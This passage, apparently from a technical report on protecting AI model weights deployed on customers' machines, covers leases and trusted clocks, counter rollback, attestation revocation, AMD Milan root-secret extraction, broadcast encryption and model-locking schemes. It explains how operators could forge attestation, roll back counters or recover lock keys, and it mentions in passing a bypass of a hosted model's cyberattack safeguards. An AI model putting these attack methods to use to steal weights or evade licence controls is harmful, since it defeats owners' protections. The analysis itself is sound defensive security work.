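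Such a counter doesn't give the date, but it measures elapsed time, which is enough for a lease. The program can record the count when it sends a renewal request and stop once 24 hours' worth of ticks have passed. If it started counting when the reply arrived instead, the operator could gain a day of use by holding the reply back for a day.

Delay is also a problem for a program that gets the date from a remote time server. A digital signature stops the operator from forging the server's reply, but a genuine reply that gives the time as noon and arrives at five past leaves the clock five minutes slow. Rejecting any reply that takes longer than five minutes keeps this error within the allowance in the worked example. Ordinary clock drift uses very little of that allowance. NTP, the usual protocol for setting clocks over a network, tolerates about 1.3 seconds of drift a day.

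Time is harder to protect in Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel once offered SGX programs a trusted clock and counters that only go up. It said the clock could enforce time limits on machines that could not reach a time server, which is what an offline lease needs. But servers never had the component that provided these services, and Intel later removed support for both from every Linux platform. In 2021, Intel told developers that SGX's own functions offered no trusted time on a Linux server and that some cloud companies used a remote source instead. Even where the clock existed, a compromised operating system could delay its readings, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks.

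*Triad* (2023) tries to fill the gap by having several SGX machines keep time together, with a remote time server as the final reference. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, rebuilt it and attacked it from a single machine. Someone who controls the operating system can make the protected program's clock run slow or fast by delaying some of the messages that calibrate it. An operator with an expiring lease would want a slow clock, to make the lease last longer. A fast clock would end other people's leases early, because machines in *Triad* adopt the highest time they receive from one another, so one bad clock can push honest machines' clocks far ahead.

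In *TriHaRd*, the same group's replacement, machines compare their clocks but do not copy them. The protocol is designed to work as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. This protects a cloud company with one hacked server, but it doesn't stop a customer that owns the whole cluster, because that customer controls every machine.

An earlier system, *T-Lease* (2020), aimed to keep leases correct even when an attacker manipulates the clock. It relied on two Intel processor features, SGX and TSX. Bettinger and colleagues say that mechanisms built on TSX depend on deprecated features.

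A TPM has its own clock, but an owner can configure it to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a 24-hour lease would last about 35 and a half hours. Many phones offer better protection for the clock because TrustZone, the protected area of an Arm processor, has direct access to a secure counter and timer. But *SoK* notes that researchers regularly find flaws in the software that runs there, and an attacker who exploits one can also access the clock.

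### Pausing the machine

A TEE does not guarantee that the program inside it will run, because the operator's software decides when the program gets processor time and can withhold it. According to *Triad*, when an SGX program resumes, it cannot determine how long it was interrupted.

If the counter is trustworthy, the operator gains little extra use by pausing the program. If the program checks its lease every minute, once resumed it can serve requests for at most the remainder of the current minute before the next check fails.

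But the code that erases the key and the weights cannot run during a pause either, so both can stay in protected memory for as long as the power is on, perhaps months after the lease has ended. *Triad* warns that an attacker can freeze a program for as long as it takes to develop an exploit. A lease can therefore limit how long the model answers requests, but the model owner, who sees only that the machine has stopped renewing, cannot be sure that the weights are gone by any particular date.

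### Counters for offline machines

A server that renews online can keep its lease in memory. If it restarts, it loses the lease and the key and has to attest again. A phone or a machine in a remote place may need to restart without a connection, so it has to store the lease on disk, where the operator can copy it.

Sealing stops the operator from reading or editing the stored lease, but not from replacing it with an older copy. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that a TEE protects a program's state only while the program is running. Once the power is off, someone can replace the stored state with an earlier version without being detected. An operator could copy a sealed file that allows 1,000 more answers, use up those answers and then restore the copy.

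The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* describes the method for small connected devices.

The Keyfort system (2026) stores a counter's current value inside a program's sealed state. When the program loads the state, it compares the stored value with the counter and rejects the state if the two differ. According to the paper, commercial TEEs rarely offer such counters, so Keyfort provides its own in software.

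The program has to raise the counter and save the new state, and the power can fail between the two steps. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on crash recovery, shows that either order can cause problems. If the program raises the counter first, a crash before the save leaves only a state with an old value, which looks exactly like an attack, and the machine cannot recover. If it saves first, two different states can carry the same value, and after a restart the program cannot tell which is newer. For a lease, raising the counter first can lock out an honest operator until the model owner helps, while saving first gives a dishonest operator a reason to cause crashes.

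Counters are also slow, and some wear out. *CRISP* (2024) calls Intel's former SGX counters impractical for both reasons and says TPM counters have similar problems. It prefers the counter built into a common type of flash storage, which is faster and lasts much longer. Raising even this counter for every answer could still wear it out. The program could instead raise it once per 1,000 answers, before serving the first, so that a crash forfeits the rest of the batch.

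A counter doesn't advance while the machine is switched off, so it can't measure how much calendar time has passed. The program can store the latest date it has read and reject any earlier one, but an operator can hold the clock just after that date. Without a trusted clock, an offline lease works better as a limit on the number of answers or hours of running time than as a calendar date.

An operator might also start two copies of the same program from one stored state. Fetzer (2023) describes LLD, a system that uses leases to control how many copies run. This works when the copies can reach whoever grants the leases. Offline, each copy must rely on a counter that the other cannot duplicate.

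### An attack on counters in flash memory

*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, November 2026) is the first practical security study of the replay-protected counters in ordinary PCs. Many PCs have a firmware TPM, which runs inside the main processor and has no permanent storage of its own, so it saves its encrypted state on a flash chip on the mainboard. In some newer machines this chip also contains monotonic counters and signs each reading with a key derived from a secret it shares with the processor.

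The researchers tested nine laptops and desktops released between 2015 and 2025. They first checked whether each machine would accept an old copy of its flash memory. Seven detected the old copy. The other two, AMD desktops whose flash chips had no counters for detecting old copies, accepted it, and their TPMs went back to an earlier count of failed logins. Three Intel machines also lacked these counters but still detected the old copy, probably because Intel's firmware has a separate counter.

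The machines with counters in flash had other weaknesses. Chips from Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market for this kind of memory, leak a session key in about a second when an attacker briefly disturbs their power supply. The attacker can then forge counter readings. AMD's firmware has a separate flaw that exists whichever company made the flash chip. It never confirms that the counter has gone up, so a device placed between the processor and the chip can block the increase. The team demonstrated the first attack on an Intel laptop from Framework and the second on an AMD laptop from HP. Both attacks required physical possession of the machine, removal of its flash chip and a custom circuit board built around a microcontroller that costs about $5.

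Werling and colleagues showed the effect by guessing PINs. Under Microsoft's documented settings, the TPM locks after 32 failed attempts and then allows another every 10 minutes. Returning the TPM to its earlier state removes that wait, which cut the worst-case time to find a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. For a six-digit PIN protecting an encrypted disk, the worst case fell from 19 years to 20 days.

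None of the vendors had committed to fixing the underlying flaws by publication. Winbond was considering a change to its chips. AMD could probably fix its flaw with a firmware update, but had only passed the report on for internal review. Microsoft agreed to recommend PINs of at least six digits.

The TPM's limit on PIN attempts is much like a lease of 32 uses, and the attack restores those uses at every restart. A model licence that stored its remaining count or latest known date in one of these firmware TPMs would probably fail the same way. A longer PIN would not help, because an operator extending a lease has nothing to guess. The study did not test model licences or server TEEs. Rolling back a count would give the owner more use of the model on that device but would not reveal the data key. A server that renews online against a fresh challenge and stores no lease does not depend on these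 counters.

The counters can also cause trouble for honest owners. During the research, the flash chip in the Framework laptop failed. A new chip would not work because the processor would not accept a new shared secret, and Framework could only offer to replace the whole mainboard. An offline model licence tied to that counter would have been lost too.

### Air-gapped sites

Some banks, government agencies and factories keep computers on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, so somebody has to carry the licence in as a file. With NVIDIA's graphics software, connected machines lease a licence from a server, while isolated ones read a file tied to the individual machine.

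*How Do You Revoke a License in a Bank That Can’t Even Ping Google?* (2025), by the software architect Arda Eren, describes a scheme for banks in which each licence names one server's hardware fingerprint. The customer also installs a signed list of withdrawn licences with an expiry date. The software checks the list daily or hourly and shuts down if it has expired, so the customer has to keep fetching new ones. The list can be left readable because it holds only that customer's licences, but nobody can alter it without breaking the signature.

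The expiry date on the list acts as a lease. If a bank moves its licence from one server to another, both can run until the old server's list expires. Eren settled on 30 days because he considered 7 too much work for customers and 90 too long a period of double use. Thirty days also fits the monthly maintenance that many banks already do. Other vendors use different periods. GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period* describes leases for industrial software that customers can set at between 7 and 54 days, with a default of 21. The files for NVIDIA's on-premises licence servers expire three years after download.

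Eren aims to make misuse impractical for mostly honest customers. The checks run in ordinary software, so a determined administrator could remove them or turn back the clock. For valuable weights, a program inside a TEE would need to check the same signed file. That program would still need a trustworthy clock, which is hard to get when the customer runs every time server on the site.

If the machine is offline, the customer can carry messages between it and the model owner. The program generates a random challenge and records the current value of its protected time-stamp counter. The customer takes the challenge to the model owner, who signs it together with a 30-day lease, and the customer brings the reply back. The program counts the 30 days from when it created the challenge, so delays in delivery use up part of the lease rather than extending it. Because an old reply does not match a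 new challenge, the program can reject it without knowing the date or keeping a stored count. But a restart erases the challenge, so the customer has to repeat the exchange after every power cut.

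## What does revocation reach, and what does it leave behind?

Revoking permission before a lease expires means changing the key broker's rules so that it refuses requests it used to grant. A machine that already has the data key is unaffected until it next has to send the broker a request.

### Six things to withdraw

| Withdrawn | What stops | When | Who has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's permission | Key releases and renewals for that customer | At the customer's next start or renewal | The key broker |
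| One device's certificate | Releases to that machine | Once each verifier has the new revocation list | The chip maker and every verifier |
| A software measurement | Releases to any machine running that program | At the next attestation after the policy changes | The key broker, and operators who need a replacement |
| A firmware version | Releases to any machine still using it | At the next attestation after the verifier raises its minimum | The verifier, machine makers and operators |
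| An attestation key | Acceptance of any evidence signed with it, genuine or forged | Once each verifier has the new revocation list | The chip maker and every verifier |
| A model version | Releases of that version's data key | At each machine's next start or renewal | The key broker and the customers using it |

The length of the lease limits the delay in every row only if each renewal repeats the full attestation. If the broker checked only the customer's account at renewal, a machine running a withdrawn program could keep renewing its lease indefinitely.

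The model owner can withdraw one customer's permission by changing a single entry in the broker's policy, without affecting anyone else. Withdrawing a model version is just as easy technically, but every customer using that version needs a replacement or has to stop work. Withdrawing a measurement affects everyone who runs the program it identifies. The owner will usually want to approve a corrected program first and give operators time to install it, and during that time the flawed program still receives keys.

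Chip makers are mainly responsible for device certificates and attestation keys. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the system for AMD's server processors, in which AMD runs an online service that supplies a certificate for each chip and a list of the certificates it has revoked. The verifier has to fetch and check this list, because a signature made with a revoked key is still mathematically valid. A verifier at an isolated site has to use a stored copy, so it will accept a newly revoked machine until somebody brings in a newer list.

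Each AMD chip has a different attestation key and certificate for each version of its firmware. If an attacker extracts the key for one old version, AMD can revoke that certificate and leave the chip usable with newer firmware. If thieves take the whole server, AMD would have to revoke all the chip's certificates. In either case somebody has to discover the theft first, because a stolen key's signatures still look valid, as Help Net Security notes.

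For some cloud companies that do not want to reveal which chip a customer is using, AMD offers another kind of attestation key, whose certificate leaves out the chip's identifier. A model owner who receives evidence signed with such a key cannot block one suspect chip and has to rely on the cloud company to take it out of service.

### Waiting for a firmware fix

Old firmware takes longer to withdraw because the fix passes through several companies. AMD releases it to the companies that build the machines and tells operators to get it from them (AMD, 2026). The release date can also depend on the processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for one flaw that were released between 10 November and 15 December 2025, with the newest family of server chips first. The operator then has to install the update and usually restart the machine. For an earlier flaw, which could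 let an attacker load malicious microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor), AMD required new microcode on every affected system and new security firmware on some of them. Attestation could not show that the fix was in place until the machine had restarted.

A model owner who rejects the old firmware on the day AMD announces a flaw will shut out honest customers whose machines have no update yet, but waiting for them gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. Even an updated machine may fail the check for a while. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's certificate service needs time to publish certificates for the new version, and until then the machine can keep signing with the old version's key.

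Checking for a minimum version number can also miss a fix. In its late 2025 package for one family of chips, AMD left the bootloader's version number unchanged and listed a separate flag that shows whether the fix is present. The newest format for AMD's attestation reports also records which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now. A verifier that compares only version numbers would miss this information.

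### Keys that change with the firmware

A verifier can trust the firmware version in a report only if old firmware cannot sign a report that claims a newer version. AMD's earlier confidential computing chips did not meet this condition, because each chip signed with one fixed key whatever firmware it was running. An attacker could install an old version with a known flaw, extract the key and then sign reports that claimed the newest version. Updating the firmware afterwards did not change the key, so the attacker could still sign false reports.

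AMD changed the design with its third generation of EPYC server processors, known as Milan. Each chip has a root secret stored in fuses, from which it derives a different attestation key for each firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the derivation as a hash chain. Versions run from 0 to 255, and the chain starts at the top:

s<sub>255</sub> = root secret

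s<sub>v−1</sub> = H(s<sub>v</sub>)

where H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. Firmware version 11 receives a value derived from the root secret by 244 hashes, and version 10 a value derived by 245. Version 11 can hash its value once more to get version 10's, so new firmware can still sign as old firmware, which AMD allows so that operators can go back to an earlier release. Version 10 cannot go the other way. (The real design repeats the process for three layers of software, each with its own version number.)

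Model owners benefit because nobody needs to know which chips an attacker has broken into. Once the verifier raises its minimum version, it rejects every attestation key extracted through the old flaw, including those whose theft went unnoticed. But anyone who obtains the root secret can start at the top of the chain and calculate the key for every version.

### The root secret on Milan

In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported extracting this secret from a Milan processor using software alone. Earlier attacks on it required physical tampering. The new attack combines an old flaw that lets an attacker run code on the chip's security processor with missing write protection for the fuses that hold the secret. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the mainboard's firmware. A server's operator has both, and can replace the firmware through the remote management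 system without opening the case.

An attacker who has a chip's root secret can forge a report from that chip claiming any firmware version and any measurement. The attacker can include the broker's fresh nonce and a public key generated on an ordinary computer. The certificate AMD publishes for that chip and version will confirm the signature, so the broker will encrypt the data key for the attacker's computer. Requiring GPU evidence as well would probably not help, because the attacker can get it from a genuine GPU, and the broker sends the data key to the supposed virtual machine. Another firmware update would probably not help either, because the attacker can calculate the key for the new version too.

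Each chip has its own root secret, so an attacker who breaks one chip cannot use it to impersonate another, though one broken chip may be enough to obtain a model's data key. Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan, the first generation with versioned keys, and do not claim that it works on later ones. AMD's Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation chips share the flaw that lets the attacker run code, but they have no versioned keys to steal.

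The researchers reported that first flaw to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the extraction of the secret on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD told them that an internal expert considered no action necessary, because the attack depends on a vulnerability the company had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls the first step a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and says it does not work on firmware released since then. The notice does not mention the root secret.

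This reply does not help a model owner who distrusts the operator, because the operator can reinstall the old firmware. According to Shen and Qin, the first code to run on the chip is permanent and does not prevent this. The 2021 fix therefore relied on the versioned keys to reveal old firmware to a verifier, but someone with the root secret can forge those keys. The researchers suggest write-protecting the fuses or enforcing error checks that would detect tampering with them, but the chip's designer would have to make either change.

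A model owner can still refuse all Milan chips, because AMD uses a separate intermediate certificate for each processor family, and a forged report from a Milan chip cannot pass as one from a newer family. But this also shuts out every honest operator with Milan servers. The alternative key that hides the chip's identity does not solve the problem, because AMD's system uses the versioned key to deliver it to the machine.

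### After the key has been copied

Everything described so far affects only future releases of a key. A thief who has already copied the data key or the readable weights no longer needs the broker.

Encrypting the weights again with a new key doesn't stop a thief who has the old key and the old encrypted file, because together they still produce the same weights. Re-encryption helps only if the thief has the key but not the file, and the owner can delete every old copy before the thief gets one. That is unlikely when the operator is the thief, because the encrypted file was on the operator's own disks. Backups and cloud storage may also contain copies.

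The owner can train a better version and release its key only to machines that pass a stricter policy. The stolen copy then falls behind the current model, but it still works as well as it did when it was stolen. This may limit the damage from lost sales, but the thief can still use any help the model could give in building a weapon.

### Reaching devices that are rarely online

A model owner cannot withdraw the version already on a device that is rarely online, except by letting its lease expire, but can prevent the device from opening the next version. The usual method is broadcast encryption, in which every device receives the same message but only permitted devices can decrypt it. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) presents two schemes for devices, such as disc players, whose factory-installed keys never change.

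To release a new version of a model under this scheme, the owner encrypts it once with a new data key. The owner then encrypts that key separately for each of several groups of devices and sends the encrypted copies with the file. Together, the groups must include every permitted device and no revoked one, and the owner tries to use as few groups as possible.

In the complete-subtree method, the devices are the leaves of a binary tree. Every branching point and leaf has its own key, and each device stores the keys on the path from its leaf to the top. If the owner has revoked no devices, a single encryption with the top key reaches all of them. If the owner revokes one of eight devices, the top key is no longer usable because the revoked device has it. The owner instead encrypts three times, using the key for the other half of the tree (four devices), the key for the neighbouring pair, and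 the key for the single device paired with the revoked one.

The subset-difference method allows groups of the form "everyone in this part of the tree except those in that smaller part", so the same revocation takes one encryption, for everyone except the revoked device.

With N devices, of which r are revoked, the complete-subtree method needs at most r·log<sub>2</sub>(N/r) encrypted keys, and subset difference needs at most 2r − 1. For 1,048,576 devices (2<sup>20</sup>) and 1,024 revocations:

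complete subtree: 1,024 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,048,576 / 1,024) = 1,024 × 10 = 10,240

subset difference: 2 × 1,024 − 1 = 2,047

At 32 bytes per encrypted key, this is at most about 328 kilobytes, compared with at most 66 for subset difference. In simulations with randomly chosen revocations, subset difference needed about 1.25 keys per revocation, or 1,280 here.

In return, each device has to store more. In this example, it holds 21 keys under the complete-subtree method and 211 under subset difference. Under subset difference, each device belongs to far more than 211 groups, a number roughly proportional to the total number of devices. It therefore stores starting values and calculates the other keys from them with a one-way function, much as AMD's chips derive the keys for older firmware from those for newer firmware. The owner chooses the starting values so that a device can calculate the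 key for any group it belongs to, but not for a group that leaves it out.

Space mattered on discs. DVD-Audio reserved 3 megabytes for this information, enough for about 10,000 revocations under the scheme then in use. Naor and colleagues calculated that subset difference would allow about 250,000. The saving may not matter for an AI model, which can take up several gigabytes. Encrypting the data key separately for each of the 1,047,552 permitted devices in the example would add only about 34 megabytes. For a billion phones, however, separate encryption would take 32 gigabytes, more than many phones have free.

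A revoked device might also save new encrypted models that it cannot open, in case its owner later registers again and receives a valid key. To prevent this, Naor and colleagues treat every unassigned identity as revoked, so a new key cannot open anything sent before it was issued. Because the unassigned identities are adjacent in the tree, this counts as at most 20 extra revocations in the example.

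The owner still has to work out whom to revoke. If somebody sells a pirate device built with stolen keys, the owner can use the paper's tracing method to test which specially encrypted messages the device opens, and so narrow down whose keys it contains. If this identifies no one, the method can still find a way to encrypt new messages that the device cannot open.

### What happened with Blu-ray

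AACS, the copy protection system for Blu-ray discs, uses the subset-difference method, as Bhattacherjee and Sarkar note in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm*. AACS also protected HD DVD, Blu-ray's rival format, and faced its first serious test within about a year of the first discs going on sale.

Hackers found keys in the memory of PC software players. In February 2007, one of them published a key that worked on all the discs released up to then. In April, the organisation that licenses AACS announced that it had revoked the affected players' keys, and the players' makers issued updates with new ones. Even customers who had done nothing wrong had to install the update to play new films. The published key still opened the old discs, because nobody could change discs already sold.

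The next key leaked in May, about a week before the first discs made under the new arrangement reached shops. It reportedly came from a preview copy of the *Matrix* trilogy. More revocations and leaks followed over the next few years.

The broadcast encryption worked, in that the revoked keys did not open the new discs. But the licensing organisation needed months to revoke a key and distribute new discs, while the hackers needed only weeks to find another key in a player they controlled. Extracting a key from a TEE should be much harder than extracting one from an ordinary PC program, but a model owner has more to lose from a single leak. Revocation can protect the new films that a studio releases every month, whereas an AI company may have only one or two models that anyone would go to this trouble to steal.

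### Switching off a hosted model

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that when customers use a model over the internet, the weights never leave the company's servers. The company can therefore withdraw the model by no longer answering requests. Users keep the answers they have already received, but have no encrypted file or data key.

The US government forced such a withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The order required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could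 not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The government acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the problem grave. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and doubts whether remote use of a model counts as an export. The weights themselves fit the law better, so an order against a company that ships them to customers abroad might have a stronger legal basis.

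The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, it allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

If Anthropic had instead supplied encrypted weights to customers' own machines under the 24-hour leases described earlier, some of those machines could have kept running the models until the following evening. Leases could last at most 85 minutes to guarantee a ninety-minute deadline with clocks that may be five minutes slow. If machines renewed halfway through each lease, a 43-minute broker outage could then stop an honest customer's machine. Hardware attestation would not have solved the nationality problem either, because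 it does not identify users, but a key broker could have applied the later list of named organisations.

Such an order cannot recall weights that a company has published in readable form. The summary of Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, states that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Some customers see this as an advantage. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes downloadable Chinese models as having no American off switch. It also reports French President Macron's warning that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch".

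Customers may therefore want to know who can order a revocation, and on what grounds, before they accept a model tied to hardware. The rules for American models are hard to find out. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers. The Center for American Progress considers the framework to have been voluntary in name only since the June order. A customer worried about a sudden order could ask for a long lease, but the model owner could not then guarantee that it would be able to obey the order in time.

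## Can a model be made useless away from its device?

Revocation cannot stop someone who already has a readable copy of the weights. Researchers have therefore tried to change the model itself so that a copy works badly, or not at all, on an unapproved device. Some build a lock into the network so that it gives good answers only if the approved device supplies a secret. Others split the model and keep one part in a TEE or on the model owner's server, so a thief who copies the exposed part still lacks the rest.

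Without the key, encrypted weights look like random numbers, but a locked or incomplete model still contains much of what the original learned. An attacker can try to repair it by fine-tuning, which means briefly training it further on a little data. If the repair takes little data and computation, the lock offers little protection, however badly the locked model performed beforehand.

### Networks that need a key

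Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and puts the total, z, through a simple function f. A 2020 design called the hardware protected neural network (HPNN) assigns a secret bit, k, to some of these neurons and stores the bits in the device. For those neurons, the device calculates

output = f(z) if k = 0

output = f(−z) if k = 1

The model owner trains the network with the sign flips in place. Suppose f is ReLU, a common function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If z is −3 and k is 1, the approved device passes on 3 and an ordinary chip passes on 0. These errors build up from layer to layer, and a small image classifier's accuracy collapses.

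Flipping a sign adds almost no overhead on the device. But reversing the signs of a neuron's weights has the same effect as flipping the sign of its total, so an attacker who learns the key can change the weights to match and run the model anywhere. HPNN also depends on a special training process, which makes it hard to apply to an existing model, as *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out.

In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried HPNN on four language models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters. In most configurations it lowered performance only slightly. Large language models are highly redundant, so they can tolerate errors that would ruin a small classifier. Earlier work cited in *LLA* found that removing a quarter of the layers from one 13-billion-parameter model does little harm.

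The researchers then flipped the signs of carefully chosen neurons, which did make the models useless, and tried to recover the key. Their attacker could query a working copy and adjust a guess at the key until the locked copy gave similar answers. Each attempt was limited to two hours on a single-GPU workstation. For one of the 4-billion-parameter models, the attack recovered the entire key.

LLA, their own lock, shuffles neurons instead of flipping signs. It picks the neurons that produce outliers, a few abnormally large values on which a language model's performance depends heavily. Let x be the outputs of these neurons, W the weights of the next layer, and K a matrix that puts the outputs in a secret order. The transposed matrix K<sup>T</sup> reverses the shuffle. The owner distributes K<sup>T</sup>W in place of W, and a small circuit in the approved accelerator applies K:

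approved accelerator: x · K · (K<sup>T</sup>W) = x · W

other hardware: x · (K<sup>T</sup>W) ≠ x · W

A further step spreads the outliers' influence across all the protected neurons. Otherwise, an attacker could restore most of the performance by finding the few positions that matter.

Without the key, all four models were unusable in every configuration. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the computation. The same kind of attack put at most 86% of the neurons back in place when LLA protected 256 neurons, and at most 38% when it protected 8,192. The shorter keys therefore look risky.

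The evidence that a locked model resists fine-tuning is weaker. Li and colleagues argue that training with a wrong key could take more computation than training from scratch, but they report no measurements. They also concede that an attacker with enough computing power could use the outputs of a working copy to train a replacement for the whole locked block. Because LLA puts every key bit in one block, the rest of the stolen model would not need repair.

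### Passports and passwords

Many image networks multiply each channel of a layer's output by a learned scale and add a learned offset. A passport layer calculates the scale and offset from its weights and a secret input, the passport, instead of storing them. The network fails if the passport is wrong.

An attacker does not have to find the passport, even if it is long and random, because fine-tuning can supply scales and offsets that work. A layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 filters has 2,359,296 weights but only 1,024 scales and offsets. If the weights are intact, a little data may be enough to learn those 1,024 numbers.

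*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes EdgePro, a method for training a network to classify correctly only with a password. EdgePro picks a few neurons at random in each layer and fixes their outputs at secret values, which serve as the password. The network is trained on correct labels when those values are in place and on random wrong labels when they are not. The owner needs to encrypt only the password, which is much smaller than the weights.

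Chen and colleagues report that EdgePro lowers accuracy by about 1% and resists fine-tuning and pruning (removing neurons that seem unimportant). Most of their tests used image classifiers with 10 to 200 categories, so the results may not carry over to language models. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker can read the device's memory at any time. The network needs the password for every answer, so such an attacker could probably copy the password from memory unless a TEE applied it.

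An older paper, *Efficient Low-Latency Dynamic Licensing for Deep Neural Network Deployment on Edge Devices* (Pham Van, Tran and colleagues, 2020), proposes selling different levels of accuracy from one model by withholding some weights from customers on a free licence. In its example, setting weights to zero in the first layers if their magnitude was between 0.5 and 0.8 cut accuracy from 98% to 70%. But the paper also compresses models by setting weights to zero and then fine-tuning to recover the accuracy, and a customer on the free licence who has some data could fine-tune the model in the same way.

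Newer locks differ in where they use the secret. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a network to perform well only when the input comes with a device-specific trigger, and *SpanKey* (2026) feeds a key into the calculation of each answer. *LymphNode* (2026) was designed as an add-on for existing networks because earlier locks typically required either full retraining or continued access to the original training data, both of which are expensive for a large model.

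Fine-tuning also weakens the lock when the customer is honest. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records, for example, changes the locked weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* avoids this by letting the customer retrain only the small set of weights that serves as the key. The experiments cover classifiers and leave out attackers who know how the method chooses those weights, though a thief could learn this from the locked weights and a published description of the method.

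### Keys taken from the chip itself

A device can generate the secret key for a lock from its own hardware instead of storing it. No factory can make every transistor identical, so chips of the same design differ slightly, and a physical unclonable function (PUF) turns those differences into a key. A common kind uses SRAM, a type of fast memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and for most cells the manufacturing differences decide which. The pattern differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same on any one chip. A fuzzy extractor, a form of error correction, removes the variation between starts so that the chip produces the same key each time.

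*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) proposes PUFs as one of three sources for "hard locks", which make a model fail completely on other hardware.

| Source of the key | What it identifies | Size of the key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles a GPU takes for a long series of additions | A family of GPUs | At most 20 bits | An attacker can guess it, or measure it on a similar GPU |
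| Rounding errors in a fixed calculation | A GPU model running one version of the software | At most 2 bits per convolution (a basic step in image networks) | A software update changes it |
| Start-up pattern of SRAM | A single chip, or a wider group | More than 256 bits | Software that can read the memory can obtain it |

They used such keys to scramble an image classifier that was 95.4% accurate. The classifier worked as before with the right key, but with any other key its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories.

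Testing one wrong key took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on the method used to scramble the weights. There are about a million 20-bit keys, so trying all of them would take one processor core between 3.6 and 33 days, and a thousand cores between 5 and 47 minutes. Each guess would take longer with a larger model. But an attacker who can rent the right kind of GPU for an hour doesn't need to guess, and the paper includes the readings for eight GPUs.

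A PUF provides a key that is too long to guess. If the lock uses that key for ordinary encryption, a thief gains nothing by fine-tuning the encrypted file, because it holds no usable weights. The approved device must still decrypt the weights to load the model, and the device's owner may then find them in memory. Clifford and colleagues say their locks do not protect against someone with physical access to the approved hardware. A PUF lock without a TEE therefore stops a thief who has only the file, and it saves the model's owner from distributing keys.

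### Number formats that few chips support

Clifford and colleagues' soft locks let the model run on other hardware but make it slow or inaccurate there. Chips store and multiply numbers in different formats, and some save time by skipping zeros. Only two of the ten accelerators the team compared supported arithmetic on four-bit integers, so a model that works well only in that format would be awkward to use on the other eight.

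To create such a model, the owner fine-tunes it with two aims at once:

loss = L(approved version) + λ · (ε − L(other version))<sup>2</sup>

L measures the model's errors, ε is the high level of error the owner wants on other hardware, and λ sets how much that aim counts. Training lowers the first term by making the approved version accurate and the second by making the other version bad. One image classifier locked this way scored 93% in its approved form and 10% with a different share of its weights set to zero. Another scored 90% in a 16-bit format and 28% in an 8-bit one. The method failed for two formats of the same size, 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers. It cut accuracy in the approved format to about 50% and barely widened the accuracy gap between the two.

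An attacker can restore the model's full accuracy without any training by imitating the approved format in software. Clifford and colleagues measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. A single matrix multiplication took 2.65 times as long when they imitated the skipping of zeros and 3.52 times as long when they imitated 8-bit integers. Processing a prompt with a whole language model, OPT-2.7B, took about 1.9 times as long in both cases. A thief would therefore need roughly twice as many GPUs to do the same work, which might deter a small company but would be unlikely to deter a government.

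Retraining gave mixed results. When the locked version had half its weights set to zero, an attacker with training data regained most of the accuracy in about five passes through the data. When only 5% or 25% were set to zero, retraining did not restore the model to the level of an unlocked one. Locked language classifiers recovered about as quickly as an ordinary model learns the same task. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights undid much of the damage, so an attacker can break a badly tuned lock without training data.

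Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort could get round them. They intend the locks to supplement encryption. They also warn that driver updates, small chip revisions and ageing hardware may lock out honest users. A lock that relies on a format that is rare today may no longer protect models already released if the next generation of chips adopts that format as standard.

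### Splitting the model

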